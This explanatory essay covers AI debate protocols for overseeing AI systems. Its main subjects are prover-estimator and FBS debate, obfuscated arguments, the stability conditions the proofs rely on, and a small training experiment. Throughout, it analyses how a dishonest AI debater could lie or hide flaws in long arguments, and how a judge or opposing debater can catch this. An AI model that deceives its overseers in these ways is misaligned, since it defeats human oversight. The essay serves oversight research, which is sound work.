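Her reward in each round is such a test, because she could compute it from the subclaims, Bob's probabilities and a set of true-or-false marks. So replacing the marks drawn from Bob's probabilities with the true answers changes her average reward by less than δ. With the true answers, the aggregator gives the current claim's true value, so her reward is the difference between that value and the probability Bob gave one round earlier, counted in the direction she named.

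Alice can gain from this difference only by picking a subclaim for which she can tell in which direction Bob was wrong. If she could do that reliably, her choice would be a test that separates his earlier probabilities from the truth, and that test can also gain her no more than δ on average. She therefore gains less than 2δ per round, and setting δ to about η/2d keeps her total gain over the whole debate at about η.

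In the last round, as an extra safeguard, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the facts for the judge to check. Like cross-examination, this stops a lying Alice from changing her story to suit the debate so far.

### Building Bob out of corrections

It remains to show that a small Bob with these probabilities exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build him with *online gradient descent*, a method that improves a set of numbers in small steps, each in response to the latest error. For q subclaims there are 2^q possible combinations of true and false. The construction goes as follows:

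1. Start with a Bob who gives every combination the same probability.
2. Look for a test, built from a few calls to Alice, that tells Bob's probabilities from the true answers by at least δ.
3. If there is one, move Bob's probabilities a little in the direction that makes this test less successful.
4. Repeat until no such test is left.

For example, Bob might start by giving 50% to every claim about what a library function does. Alice may be able to recognise the claims that cite current documentation, nearly all of which are true. A test that picks out these claims would then show that 50% is too low for them. Bob then raises his probability for these claims, and in later debates he uses Alice's strategy to identify them.

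A standard theorem about gradient descent limits how many times this can happen. With five subclaims and a δ of 0.1, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound comes to about 29,000 corrections. The bound depends only on the number of subclaims and δ, so it is the same for questions about primes, legal contracts or quantum physics. The finished Bob is a list of these corrections, which he applies in sequence to each new set of subclaims without having to solve them.

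The size of his circuit has three factors of 2^q. One comes from the number of corrections, one from applying each correction to every combination, and one from writing out the whole distribution. Their product, 2^(3q), is 64 for two subclaims, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant.

### What "there is a Bob" means

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their gradient descent algorithm "cannot be run". Its second step compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which can be obtained only with exponential computing power. Anyone who had those answers would not need a debate. The proof shows that a short list of corrections would make Bob win, but it gives no feasible way to find those corrections.

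A good strategy for Bob can exist without anyone being able to identify it. As an extreme case, suppose that many debates depend on the same unsolved conjecture. One Bob always gives the conjecture a probability of 100%, and another always gives it 0%. Both are tiny, and one of them has perfect probabilities, but nobody knows which. The corrections in the general proof can also contain information that nobody has, because the direction of each correction depends on the true answers.

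Prover-estimator debate was designed to help debaters who cannot find a short refutation that exists, but its proof relies on a small strategy that somebody still has to find. A good strategy for Bob, the estimator, also resembles a witness, because one can recognise it by running many debates against a fixed Alice and measuring her average payoff.

But this search should be easier in practice than the search for a factor or a crashing input, because one Bob can serve for all the questions in the distribution, while each obfuscated argument requires a new search for its flaw. Training also does not have to follow the construction in the proof. Bob is trained to lower Alice's payoff, which depends on his probabilities and on people's answers in the final round, so nobody has to supply the true answers to the large claims in between. If training finds a Bob who does nearly as well as the best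 one in his class, the soundness bound applies to him too, with a small allowance for the difference. For the conjecture, if the debates end in claims that people can check, an Alice who keeps attacking Bob's probability in the right direction will keep gaining, and training can use her gains to correct him.

The theory leaves open whether gradient-based training will find such a Bob for realistic tasks. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, raised this in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asking Barnes whether she doubted the result because the mere existence of a small Bob was "too weak to be practically relevant". Barnes answered that she had always been concerned about completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her reply explains why a guarantee for Bob is not enough by itself, but it does not settle Pfau's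 question.

Mistakes by human judges are also a problem. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make people's answers contradict one another. Bob would then have to disagree with either the judge at the end or his own earlier probabilities, and Alice could benefit in both cases. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue, and pointed out that it can make the answer wrong even if people go through the entire argument without debate rules to shorten the work.

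### Why Alice has to commit first

The soundness theorem guarantees that for every Alice there is a Bob who holds down her payoff, but not that one Bob can do this against every Alice. The construction removes the tests that a particular Alice could use. If she then learns to recognise a new kind of true subclaim, Bob's old probabilities may let her profit, and he needs new corrections.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, plays the best response to it. The leader knows this and chooses the strategy that gives the leader the best outcome after the follower responds. Alice has to lead because Bob is built from her strategy. Leading does not hurt an honest Alice, since her strategy of always telling the truth is meant to work against any Bob.

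They prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided she nearly always has suitable honest arguments. In an approximate equilibrium, each player may fall short of the best possible payoff by up to α. To guarantee more than 95% correct answers, ε is set to 1%. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, α then has to be below about 0.00004 points, in a game whose last round alone can be worth up to one point. The theorem may therefore not cover a Bob who misses slightly more of Alice's lies than the best Bob would.

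In doubly-efficient debate, Bob has one strategy that works against every liar. Li and colleagues call the prover-estimator guarantee "technically much weaker" because Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. They argue that training is much more stable when each player has a strategy that works well whatever the other player does. In the protocol they published in October 2026, Bob can calculate his strategy directly from Alice's split.

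The weaker equilibrium matters most if Alice keeps changing how she lies. If she switches to a new kind of lie once Bob has caught up with the old one, training can reward the new lies until he catches up again. Whether this cycle dies out depends on how fast the two learn, which the equilibrium theorem does not address.

### Correct on average

The soundness theorem limits Alice's average payoff over a distribution of questions, but she can still lie and do very well on a single question. In the factoring debate, a lying Alice who says "too high" gains nearly a full point on the rare occasions when her interval contains the factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the payoff as imperfectly correlated with correctness.

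This can be enough for training, where a model's behaviour depends on the rewards from many questions. It is much less useful to someone who wants to settle one important question. Rare lies also have little effect on an average. If Alice lies about one question in 10,000, the bound on her payoff falls by only one ten-thousandth of the starting reward, and η has to be smaller than that to detect the difference. This η is 1,000 times smaller than the one needed to catch an Alice who lies about one question in ten, and it makes the bound on the size of Bob's circuit a million times larger.

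The questions also have to come from the distribution used to build Bob. His corrections make him accurate on average for those questions and for the subclaims that Alice's strategy produces from them. If the questions change after training, he may be badly wrong about the new ones in a way that Alice can recognise.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that this kind of average-case analysis was necessary, but left open the question of exactly why. Three months later, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, gave a guarantee that holds for each individual question. It covers the same class of problems but uses different debate rules.

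### Advice for training

In practice, the leader-follower order means updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Alice's rewards then come from debates against a Bob who has had time to adapt to her current strategy. If Bob lags behind, she learns to exploit him.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend giving the two debaters different jobs. Alice should propose and defend a solution, and Bob should look for flaws and judge how plausible the evidence is. In most experiments, the debaters have differed only in who speaks first. Separate jobs suit open-ended tasks, in which somebody has to produce a solution before anyone can dispute it.

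Bob needs to express his uncertainty as numbers. A developer could get these by asking a language model the same question many times and counting its answers, or by reading the probability that the model gives to the word "true". For instance, both debaters could go through an argument one step at a time and say whether each claim seems true, and the developer could compare their probabilities. Brown-Cohen and Irving suspected that the exact protocol would be too restrictive for a working training method, and they expected experimenters to keep its main features but change the details.

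According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a developer can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff. If she has no suitable honest arguments and often answers wrongly, her payoff will fall below a known threshold. But this inference works only if Bob is good, because a high payoff may mean either that Alice is honest or that Bob is too weak to stop her from lying. To check, a developer would want to keep training Bob against a frozen copy of Alice and see whether her payoff drops.

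### A first attempt

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used a version of the protocol to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages that often run to several thousand words. Alice claimed that an answer was correct and split this claim into subclaims. A stronger language model replaced the human judge.

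Guan and Hou followed the advice about the order of training, updating Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth. They trained Bob to minimise his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth. If a claim is true, giving it a probability of 50% results in a score of 0.25, and giving it 90% results in 0.01.

Neither debater learned much. In the main run, with the smallest model, Bob's Brier score varied a little less than without training but did not steadily improve. His accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's strategy barely changed, and her average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though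 he could see the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute this failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how gradient-based training works, and say that scale does not explain it. Their evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. They list the small models and shallow debates among the likely causes, and say that their results should not count as a refutation of the protocol. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, because learning had already failed in ordinary debates.

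The training gave Bob more help than the theory assumes he will have. The stronger model labelled his subclaims true or false, so he could learn directly from answers that are unavailable for hard questions, although Guan and Hou suspected many of the labels were unreliable. He still did not learn to give good probabilities. The experiment therefore did not test whether a capable Bob can learn to do so from the debates alone, which the soundness theorem leaves open.

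## What does it cost to win without finding the flaw?

Bob beats an obfuscated argument by spreading his doubt over its subclaims, but he can do the same to a sound argument. Suppose the number in the factoring debate is prime, and an honest Alice claims that none of the five intervals contains a factor. A dishonest Bob gives her main claim a probability of 0%. He then gives each interval an 80% chance of containing no factor and says that exactly one contains a factor. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities if the number were composite.

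Alice can say that 80% is too low, and this time she is right about every interval. But if Bob keeps his probabilities consistent for five levels, she gains only 0.00032 points. A liar with a composite number averages zero points, so Alice's score barely differs from the liar's.

An honest Alice can therefore count on winning only with arguments that survive small doubts about all their subclaims, so the protocol can't be relied on to establish true claims that have no such argument. It also requires more computation, because Bob needs more accurate probabilities when small errors matter more. Both drawbacks depend on how fast small doubts about subclaims can grow into a large doubt about the conclusion.

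### How fast doubts grow

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this growth with a number, ρ. Suppose Bob assigns a probability of at most ε to the wrong answer on each subclaim. The split is *ρ-stable* if he must then assign a probability of at most ρ × ε to the wrong answer on the main claim, whatever he says about how the subclaims depend on one another. If ρ is 2 and Bob has 10% doubt about each subclaim, he can have at most 20% doubt about the main claim.

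The same number has a longer history in query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. There it is called *fractional block sensitivity*, or FBS. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers, if they all changed at once, would change the conclusion. To find the FBS, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B and solve this problem:

We give each block B a nonnegative weight w_B and choose the weights to maximize their sum, provided that, for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

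The largest possible sum is the FBS. It depends on the aggregator and on the true answers to the subclaims.

The smallest valid ρ equals the FBS because Bob faces the same problem that defines the FBS when he tries to deny a true conclusion. He has to assign a probability to each set of answers that might be wrong. The sets that contain a given subclaim can have a total probability of at most ε, the limit on his doubt about that subclaim. His doubt about the conclusion is the total probability of the sensitive blocks. Dividing the probabilities by ε gives the weights in the definition, so his doubt about the conclusion can reach ε times the FBS, up to 100%.

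For example, suppose a claim holds if most of its five subclaims are true, and four of them are. Two of the true subclaims would have to be false to change the majority. The four true subclaims form six pairs, and each subclaim belongs to three of them, so each pair can have a weight of 1/3, for a total of 2. If Bob may give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, he gives each pair a 3.3% chance of being the false one, and the conclusion a 20% chance of being wrong.

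For a vote like this, the FBS is the number of true subclaims divided by the number that would have to be false to change the result. The last column below shows how much doubt about each true subclaim is enough for Bob to deny the conclusion completely.

| How the subclaims support the conclusion | True subclaims that must be false to change it | ρ | Doubt Bob needs about each |
|---|---|---|---|
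| AND, all 5 true | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| AND, all q true | 1 | q | 1/q |
| Majority, 4 of 5 true | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Majority, two thirds of a large number true | A quarter of the true ones | 4 | 25% |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Majority, all 99 true | 50 | 1.98 | 51% |

A majority of 50 out of 99 is almost as fragile as an AND of 50 claims, because one mistake overturns it. Li and colleagues describe a social-science claim that people would accept if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers are correct and support the claim, Bob has to check all 50.

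They argue that people should be suspicious of such an argument anyway when each step relies on fuzzy human judgment. The definition of stability supports this. If people misjudge each paper 1% of the time, and their mistakes can be related in any way, a conclusion supported by 50 of 99 papers can be wrong up to 50% of the time. If two thirds of the papers support it, it can be wrong at most about 4% of the time. Researchers who combine many studies often make a similar check by dropping one study at a time to see whether the overall result changes.

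But this defence does not cover every fragile argument. A mathematical proof can need all of its thousand steps and still be completely reliable, because each step is certain. An honest Alice knows this, but a dishonest Bob can claim that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

### What an honest Alice earns

The completeness theorem states what Alice needs in order to win with the truth. She has to be able to solve the question and every subclaim in her own tree of arguments, and every split has to be ρ-stable. If so, her average payoff over d levels is at least

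1/ρ^(d+1),

even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. The average is only over the random draws in the debate, so the guarantee applies to each question that meets the conditions. If each condition fails for at most 1% of questions, the theorem covers at least 98% of them.

Alice says that Bob's probability is too low if the current claim is true and too high if it is false. She then continues with the subclaim for which his probability is furthest from the truth.

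Her rewards have to grow because Bob can make his error smaller at every level. Suppose a debate has two levels and each true claim has five subclaims. Four of the five are true, and a majority is enough. Then ρ is 2. The starting reward is 1/8 of a point, the rewards in the next two rounds count for 1/4 and 1/2, and the judge's final ruling counts in full.

Alice's main claim is true, but Bob gives it 0%, so she misses the starting reward of 0.125. Bob can now return to the truth at three points:

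- He can give correct probabilities for the first five subclaims. The majority then comes out true, contradicting his 0%, and Alice gains 1 × 1/4 = 0.25.
- He can give the four true subclaims 50% each and say that exactly two of them are false, which agrees with his 0%. Alice picks one. If he gives correct probabilities for its subclaims, they contradict his 50%, and she gains 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25.
- He can keep his story consistent again by giving the next four true subclaims 75% each. The judge then rules that the one Alice picked is true, and she gains 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

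His error halves at each level while the reward doubles, so he gains nothing by delaying. In all three cases he saves 0.125 and loses 0.25. If every round counted equally, he could save a whole point at the start and lose only a quarter of a point at the end.

The same rules don't protect Alice if her subclaims must all be true. Bob again assigns her main claim a probability of 0%, then assigns each of the five subclaims 80% and says that exactly one is false. Alice picks one and says that 80% is too low. Bob repeats the trick, so the subclaim she picked comes out false and she loses 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. She gets back only 0.2 from the judge's ruling on the last subclaim. If she instead says that 80% is about right, Bob can tell the truth from then on, and she earns nothing. Even though she knows the answer to every question in the debate, she cannot secure the 0.125 points that the theorem guarantees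 for a stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and Irving call stability an assumption "required for usefulness, but not for safety", because an honest Bob can keep a liar's payoff low even without stability. Usefulness and safety are harder to separate in training, because Alice learns to be honest only if honesty earns more than lying, and on questions without stable arguments it may not. A developer could tell from her low average payoff not to rely on her answers, but would still lack an honest system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, lists stability as an assumption the protocol needs to function.

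### The 2026 correction

The theory first appeared in a 2025 preprint by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning Bob's probability for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The last three authors listed on the 2026 revision found the error. The revision instead uses marginal probabilities, meaning Bob's overall probability for each subclaim. The definition and theorem above are the corrected ones.

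For example, suppose all three sets of tests for the pull request are sound, a majority is enough, and Bob may doubt each set by at most 10%. If this limit applies to his conditional probabilities, he has to give each set at least a 90% chance of being sound, whether or not the others are. His doubt that a majority are sound can then be at most 2.8%.

If the limit applies only to his overall probabilities, he can say that the sets fail in pairs and give each of the three pairs a 5% chance of failing together. Each set belongs to two pairs, so he still gives each one 90%, but his doubt about the majority is now 15%. He must then give the second set only 50% if the first has failed. That conditional probability is wrong by 50 percentage points, but the first set fails only 10% of the time.

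The correction also changed what stability can achieve. The 2025 preprint required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank at every level. With marginal probabilities, ρ is at least 1 whenever any change in the answers could change the conclusion, because Bob can put all his permitted doubt on a single sensitive block. If a majority of many pieces of evidence decides the conclusion, ρ is close to 2 even when they all agree. But the revised theorem gives Alice a guarantee for any value of ρ, although the guarantee may be too small to be useful.

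The preprint also suggested a way to make an argument stable. Alice offers several independent pieces of evidence for each human judgment and lets the majority decide, much as John von Neumann proposed in 1956 for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. This can lower ρ, but the majority has to be reliable. Five studies based on the same faulty dataset could all support a false claim. The protocol does not check for this, so the judge needs some other reason to believe the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether people could accurately judge the independence of even three pieces of evidence, and how often independent evidence exists in practice.

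### What Bob has to compute

Fragile arguments also require more computation from Bob. The bound on his circuit size, O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), grows as η, the extra margin that a lying Alice can earn, shrinks. For lying to be a bad strategy, η must be small compared with the honest payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), so the equilibrium theorem sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1). Here ε determines the share of correct answers that the theorem guarantees, 1 − 5ε, and no longer stands for Bob's doubt.

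Substituting this margin gives

O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²·ρ^(2d+2)/ε²).

With the width and ε fixed, Bob's cost grows roughly like ρ^(2d), while the number of leaves, the claims at the bottom of the tree, is q^d. His cost therefore grows more slowly than the number of leaves only if ρ is below the square root of q. When every claim is an AND, ρ equals q, so his cost grows like the square of the number of leaves and he would do better to check every leaf.

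A calculation from the bound shows how much the other factors matter. Take five subclaims per split, five levels, a ρ of 2 and an ε of 0.1, which guarantees only that more than half of Alice's answers are correct. Then η is 0.1/64, or about 0.0016, and the factors are:

- q·2^(3q) = 5 × 32,768 = 163,840
- d² = 25
- 1/η² = 640² = 409,600

Their product is about 1.7 trillion, which must be multiplied by the length of the question and by a constant the theorem does not state. If that constant is 1 and the question is 1,000 bits long, the circuit has about 1.7 quadrillion gates, each of which may run Alice's strategy once. The tree has only 3,125 leaves, few enough for doubly-efficient debate.

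For larger trees, Bob's work grows about fourfold with each level, apart from the factor d², while the number of leaves grows fivefold. With the same constant and question length, the formula falls below the number of leaves only when the tree has 157 levels and about 10^110 leaves. Wider splits do not help much. A majority with a ρ of 4 needs at least 17 subclaims for Bob's work to grow more slowly than the tree, and at that width the factor 2^(3q) alone is more than 2 × 10^15.

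These figures are upper bounds from a proof that a suitable Bob exists, so they don't estimate how much computation training would take. A trained network might do the same job with far less computation. But the figures do mean that the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a saving in computation on any tree of practical size with these settings. The dependence on ρ is harder to avoid, since Li and colleagues later proved that about ρ^d questions are necessary when the judge is a black box.

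Whoever sets the rules has to make a tradeoff, because a lower ρ makes Bob's task easier but excludes more true claims. Setting ρ to 5 would admit every argument with five subclaims per split, because the FBS cannot exceed the number of subclaims. But over five levels, the honest payoff would fall from 1/64 of a point to 1/15,625, and the calculation for Bob's circuit would rise from 1.7 trillion to 100 quadrillion, before multiplying by the length of the question.

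### Knowledge without a stable argument

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said the technical work had impressed her, but she did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and believed it would change in the next version, but the July 2026 revision kept it.

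Her main reason was that the protocol does not solve the problem in the 2020 report's examples, which is how to tell certain long, honest arguments from dishonest ones. An honest argument about physics might need 25 claims to be true at once. If Bob doubts each of them by 4%, the largest disagreement reported in those debates, he can deny the conclusion completely.

Barnes could imagine that this problem seldom matters. Obfuscated arguments might be hard to build for most claims, and she thought it plausible that her own method for building them would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. Or nearly everything debaters know might be supported by a short, stable argument. The honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find things debaters know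 that have no short, stable argument, even if they might be rare.

One was Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without examples of translated text. It may know what a sentence means from patterns across everything it has read, but those patterns don't give it a few separate pieces of evidence that a judge could check.

Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps to be correct. She called the definition "pretty strong" because it required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. That was true of the 2025 definition, but the corrected one allows errors to grow, so it admits a proof with two steps per split when ρ is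 2. However, a proof with 1,024 steps has ten levels of such splits, and the honest payoff is then 1/2,048 of a point.

Barnes also pointed out that stability and compactness trade off. Alice can make an argument more stable by adding evidence, but the debaters then have more to go through. Barnes thinks the important thing is how quickly the debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest.

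Another commenter gave the example of whether the largest human is male. Among billions of people, a small average difference in size can decide the sex of the largest, so the answer can depend on whether a randomly chosen man has slightly more or slightly less than a 50% chance of being larger than a randomly chosen woman. An argument that relies on estimating that chance would be unstable near 50%. Someone could still settle the question by finding the largest people and measuring them, so the instability of this argument does not show that the claim has no stable one.

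Pfau's example is harder to get around. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of theorem X but the judge cannot, and they debate whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different correct proof that uses an unusual method. The honest debater can only show which proof the textbook is likely to contain by appealing to what mathematicians find natural or clear. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like here. He suggested using a set of such problems to test how often stable arguments exist, and regarded them as a stand-in for research advice in general.

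Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He said his group hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments, because experiments after 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving had also written in their post that the paper did not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

In reply to Kwa, Irving added that stability and compactness are not enough, because Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims. She could make almost any argument stable with an algebraic encoding, which extends a calculation to many extra values that must all be consistent. An error would then affect many of these values, and each affected value would be evidence of it. But a bounded Alice may be unable to compute the values, in which case she could not defend the argument even though it was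 stable.

Barnes and Irving therefore mostly agree on what the theorem establishes. It protects the judge from a liar whose argument has a flaw nobody can find, but it disadvantages honest debaters whose arguments are fragile. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how much of what AI systems know can be supported by a stable argument that they can also defend, and nobody has measured that.

### Leaving proofs to a proof checker

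Some strictly conjunctive claims, in which every step has to be right, do not need a debate, because a computer can check a formal proof of them in a language such as Lean. A proof checker does not estimate probabilities, so Bob cannot spread small doubts over the steps. For example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's AI Claude and released it in November as 17 million lines of Lean. The communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

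Proof checking means that debate doesn't have to give up on many claims in mathematics and some about software. It would also settle Alice's claim that her number is prime, since a computer can check a formal proof that the primality test works and then run the test. But somebody still has to find the proof, and a debate about software may depend on whether the formal specification matches what users want.

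The remaining difficulty is claims that debaters can solve but whose arguments are both fragile and informal. A contract that is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its passages are right has the same structure as a 1,000-step proof. But a proof checker cannot decide whether a lawyer would accept a passage, and Bob can reject the whole contract by doubting each passage by a tenth of a percentage point.

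## Can Bob sample subclaims with calculated odds?

Prover-estimator debate relies on a strategy for Bob that exists in theory, but nobody knows how to compute it. In 2026 Li and colleagues proposed *FBS debate*, in which Bob can compute his strategy from Alice's argument. He no longer estimates how likely the subclaims are. He either shows that her argument is too fragile, and wins at once, or picks one of her subclaims at random and makes her defend it.

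For example, people might accept a statistical assumption if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers meet both conditions. If in fact no majority does, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts in her favour. Bob doesn't need to suspect any particular paper. He can open one of those she counts at random and have at least a 25% chance of finding it misreported. After 16 draws, his chance of finding at least one misreported paper is about 99%, whether the literature has a hundred papers or ten thousand.

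### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the aggregator, the number of levels d, and a limit ρ on how fragile each split may be. Alice answers the question yes or no. Each level then has four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true or false.
2. If the aggregator, applied to her answers, doesn't give the answer she is defending, she loses.
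3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity (FBS) of the split. If it is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using odds from the same calculation, and Alice defends her answer to it at the next level.

After d levels, a person answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer agrees.

In prover-estimator debate, stability depends on the true answers to the subclaims, which Bob may not know. In FBS debate, Bob does the calculation with Alice's answers, so he needs only her list and the aggregator. When Alice is honest, the two conditions are the same because her answers are true.

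Bob can also prove an objection in step 3. Suppose a majority of five subclaims decides each claim, the limit is 2, and Alice says that exactly three subclaims are true. If any one of those three were false, the majority would change. Bob names the three as separate sensitive blocks and gives each a weight of 1. The total of 3 exceeds the limit, which the judge can confirm by arithmetic. A dishonest Bob therefore cannot raise the objection against a split that respects the limit. The proof shows that the argument is fragile, and Bob can find it without knowing the subject.

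### Where the odds come from

The definition of FBS puts weights on sensitive blocks and makes their total as large as possible. This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under conditions that are themselves sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual puts the weights on subclaims:

Each subclaim i has a weight t_i of at least 0. The weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and the total weight is as small as these constraints allow.

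*Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) calls such weights a fractional hitting set. A hitting set is a set of subclaims that includes at least one from every sensitive block, and the fractional version can give a subclaim a weight between 0 and 1. By a standard theorem on linear programs, the smallest total in the dual equals the largest total in the original problem, which is the FBS.

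Bob picks subclaim i with probability equal to its weight t_i divided by the total weight. In a vote, this gives equal odds to all the subclaims that Alice counts in her favour. Other aggregators give unequal odds. Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because the trial data are authentic and at least two of three analyses show an effect. She says that all four subclaims are true. The conclusion changes if the data are fake or if any two analyses are wrong. The best weights are 1 for the data and ½ for each analysis, 2.5 in total, so Bob checks the data 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim. If he picked evenly among the four, he would have only a 25% chance of catching fake data.

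The calculation is easy for small splits. When Alice says that four of five subclaims are true and a majority decides, there are 16 sensitive blocks, but each contains at least one of six pairs, so Bob only has to consider the pairs. But with 20 subclaims and an arbitrary aggregator, there can be about a million blocks. For a simple vote of any size, Bob can get the weights directly from the number of votes.

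Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* had already studied essentially the same quantity outside the context of debate. The quantity is the number of questions a randomized verifier needs to ask to check a list of answers from an untrusted source. The verifier can fix the probability of asking each question in advance, because adapting to earlier answers reduces the number of questions by at most a constant factor.

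### Why a liar cannot avoid the odds

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and her split passes both checks. Her list of answers leads to the wrong conclusion, and the true answers would lead to the right one. Correcting all her wrong entries at once would therefore change the conclusion, so these entries form a sensitive block, B.

The weights in B add up to at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ. Bob's chance of picking a wrong entry is therefore

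(sum of t_i over B) / (sum of all t_i) ≥ 1/ρ.

If Bob picks a subclaim that Alice answered wrongly, she has to defend that answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. So with probability at least ρ^(−d), Alice either loses by failing a check along the way or reaches the bottom still defending a wrong answer, and the person contradicts her.

Alice may have unlimited computing power and can choose where to put her wrong entries. But the weights cover every sensitive block at once, so Bob doesn't have to know which one she used. Obfuscation doesn't help her, because his odds don't depend on whether he can solve the subclaims.

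An honest Alice wins every time if she has a tree of arguments within the limit and can answer every subclaim in it, so a single loss shows that she made a mistake or lied. Li and colleagues calculate that about ρ^d × log n debates will expose a false answer to a question of length n, with a chance of failure that shrinks polynomially as n grows.

A short program could play Bob's part by solving the linear program and drawing random numbers, so the protocol needs no second AI and is close to a random audit of a single AI's argument. The protocol is related to the single-prover proofs of Chen and colleagues, who assume a kind of robustness that implies a low FBS.

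### Five levels of five subclaims

The earlier example of random choice had five subclaims per split and five levels, so 3,125 leaves. Now suppose that a majority decides each claim, the limit is 2, and Alice always says four of the five subclaims are true. The weights are ½ for each of these four and 0 for the one she concedes, so Bob picks each of the four with probability 25%.

If the current claim is false, at least two of the four subclaims Alice hasn't conceded must be false (at least three if the one she concedes is actually true), so Bob picks a false one at least half the time. Over five levels, his chance of picking a false one every time is at least 1/32. Picking evenly among all five subclaims would lower that to about 1/98, because he would sometimes pick the one Alice has already conceded.

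After about 145 debates, Bob's chance of catching the lie at least once is 99%. Each debate ends with at most one question to a person, so people answer at most 145 questions instead of judging 3,125 leaves.

Comparing random sampling with a check of all 3,125 leaves makes it look better than it should, however. Three true subclaims are enough for a majority of five, so the judge could ask Alice for her best three at each split and check only those. Aaronson calls such a set a *certificate*, meaning a set of answers that settles the result whatever the others are. This check requires 3^5 = 243 leaves and has no chance of error. In a tree this small, random sampling uses 98 fewer questions than the certificate check but has a 1% risk of error.

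The saving is larger for deeper trees and wider splits:

| Tree, with a majority deciding each claim | All leaves | Leaves in a full certificate | Debates for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levels, 4 of 5 true | 3,125 | 243 | About 145 |
| 10 levels, 4 of 5 true | About 9.8 million | 59,049 | About 4,700 |
| 3 levels, two thirds of 99 true | 970,299 | 125,000 | About 290 |

The figures also hold only if an honest Alice never loses. If a person misjudged the final question in 1% of debates, an honest Alice would have about a 23% chance of winning all 145. The judge would then have to compare how often she loses with how often a liar would. In the five-level tree, the rates are 1% for the honest Alice and about 4% for a liar who is as hard to catch as possible. In the ten-level tree, they are 1% and about 1.1%, so telling them apart would take far more debates than the table shows.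 The theory avoids this problem by treating whatever the human-judgment oracle returns as the truth.

### When every subclaim has to be true

If Alice says that all five subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, each subclaim is its own sensitive block. Each block has weight 1, so the fractional block sensitivity (FBS) is 5. Bob therefore picks each subclaim with a probability of 20%, and his chance of picking the false one at all five levels is one in 3,125, the same as if he had chosen uniformly at random without calculating the weights.

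Bob would need about 14,400 debates for 99% confidence, more than four times the number of leaves, because he would often draw the same leaf again at random. The judge would do better to check every leaf once.

With a limit of 2, the debate would never get that far, because Alice would lose at the first split. This also stops the factoring trick immediately, because a liar who says that none of five intervals contains a factor has offered an AND of five subclaims. Bob wins without needing an opinion about the number. But an honest Alice with a real prime also loses if she uses those intervals. The contract with 1,000 passages has the same problem, since she would need a limit of at least 1,000 to defend it as a single list of passages that all have to be right.

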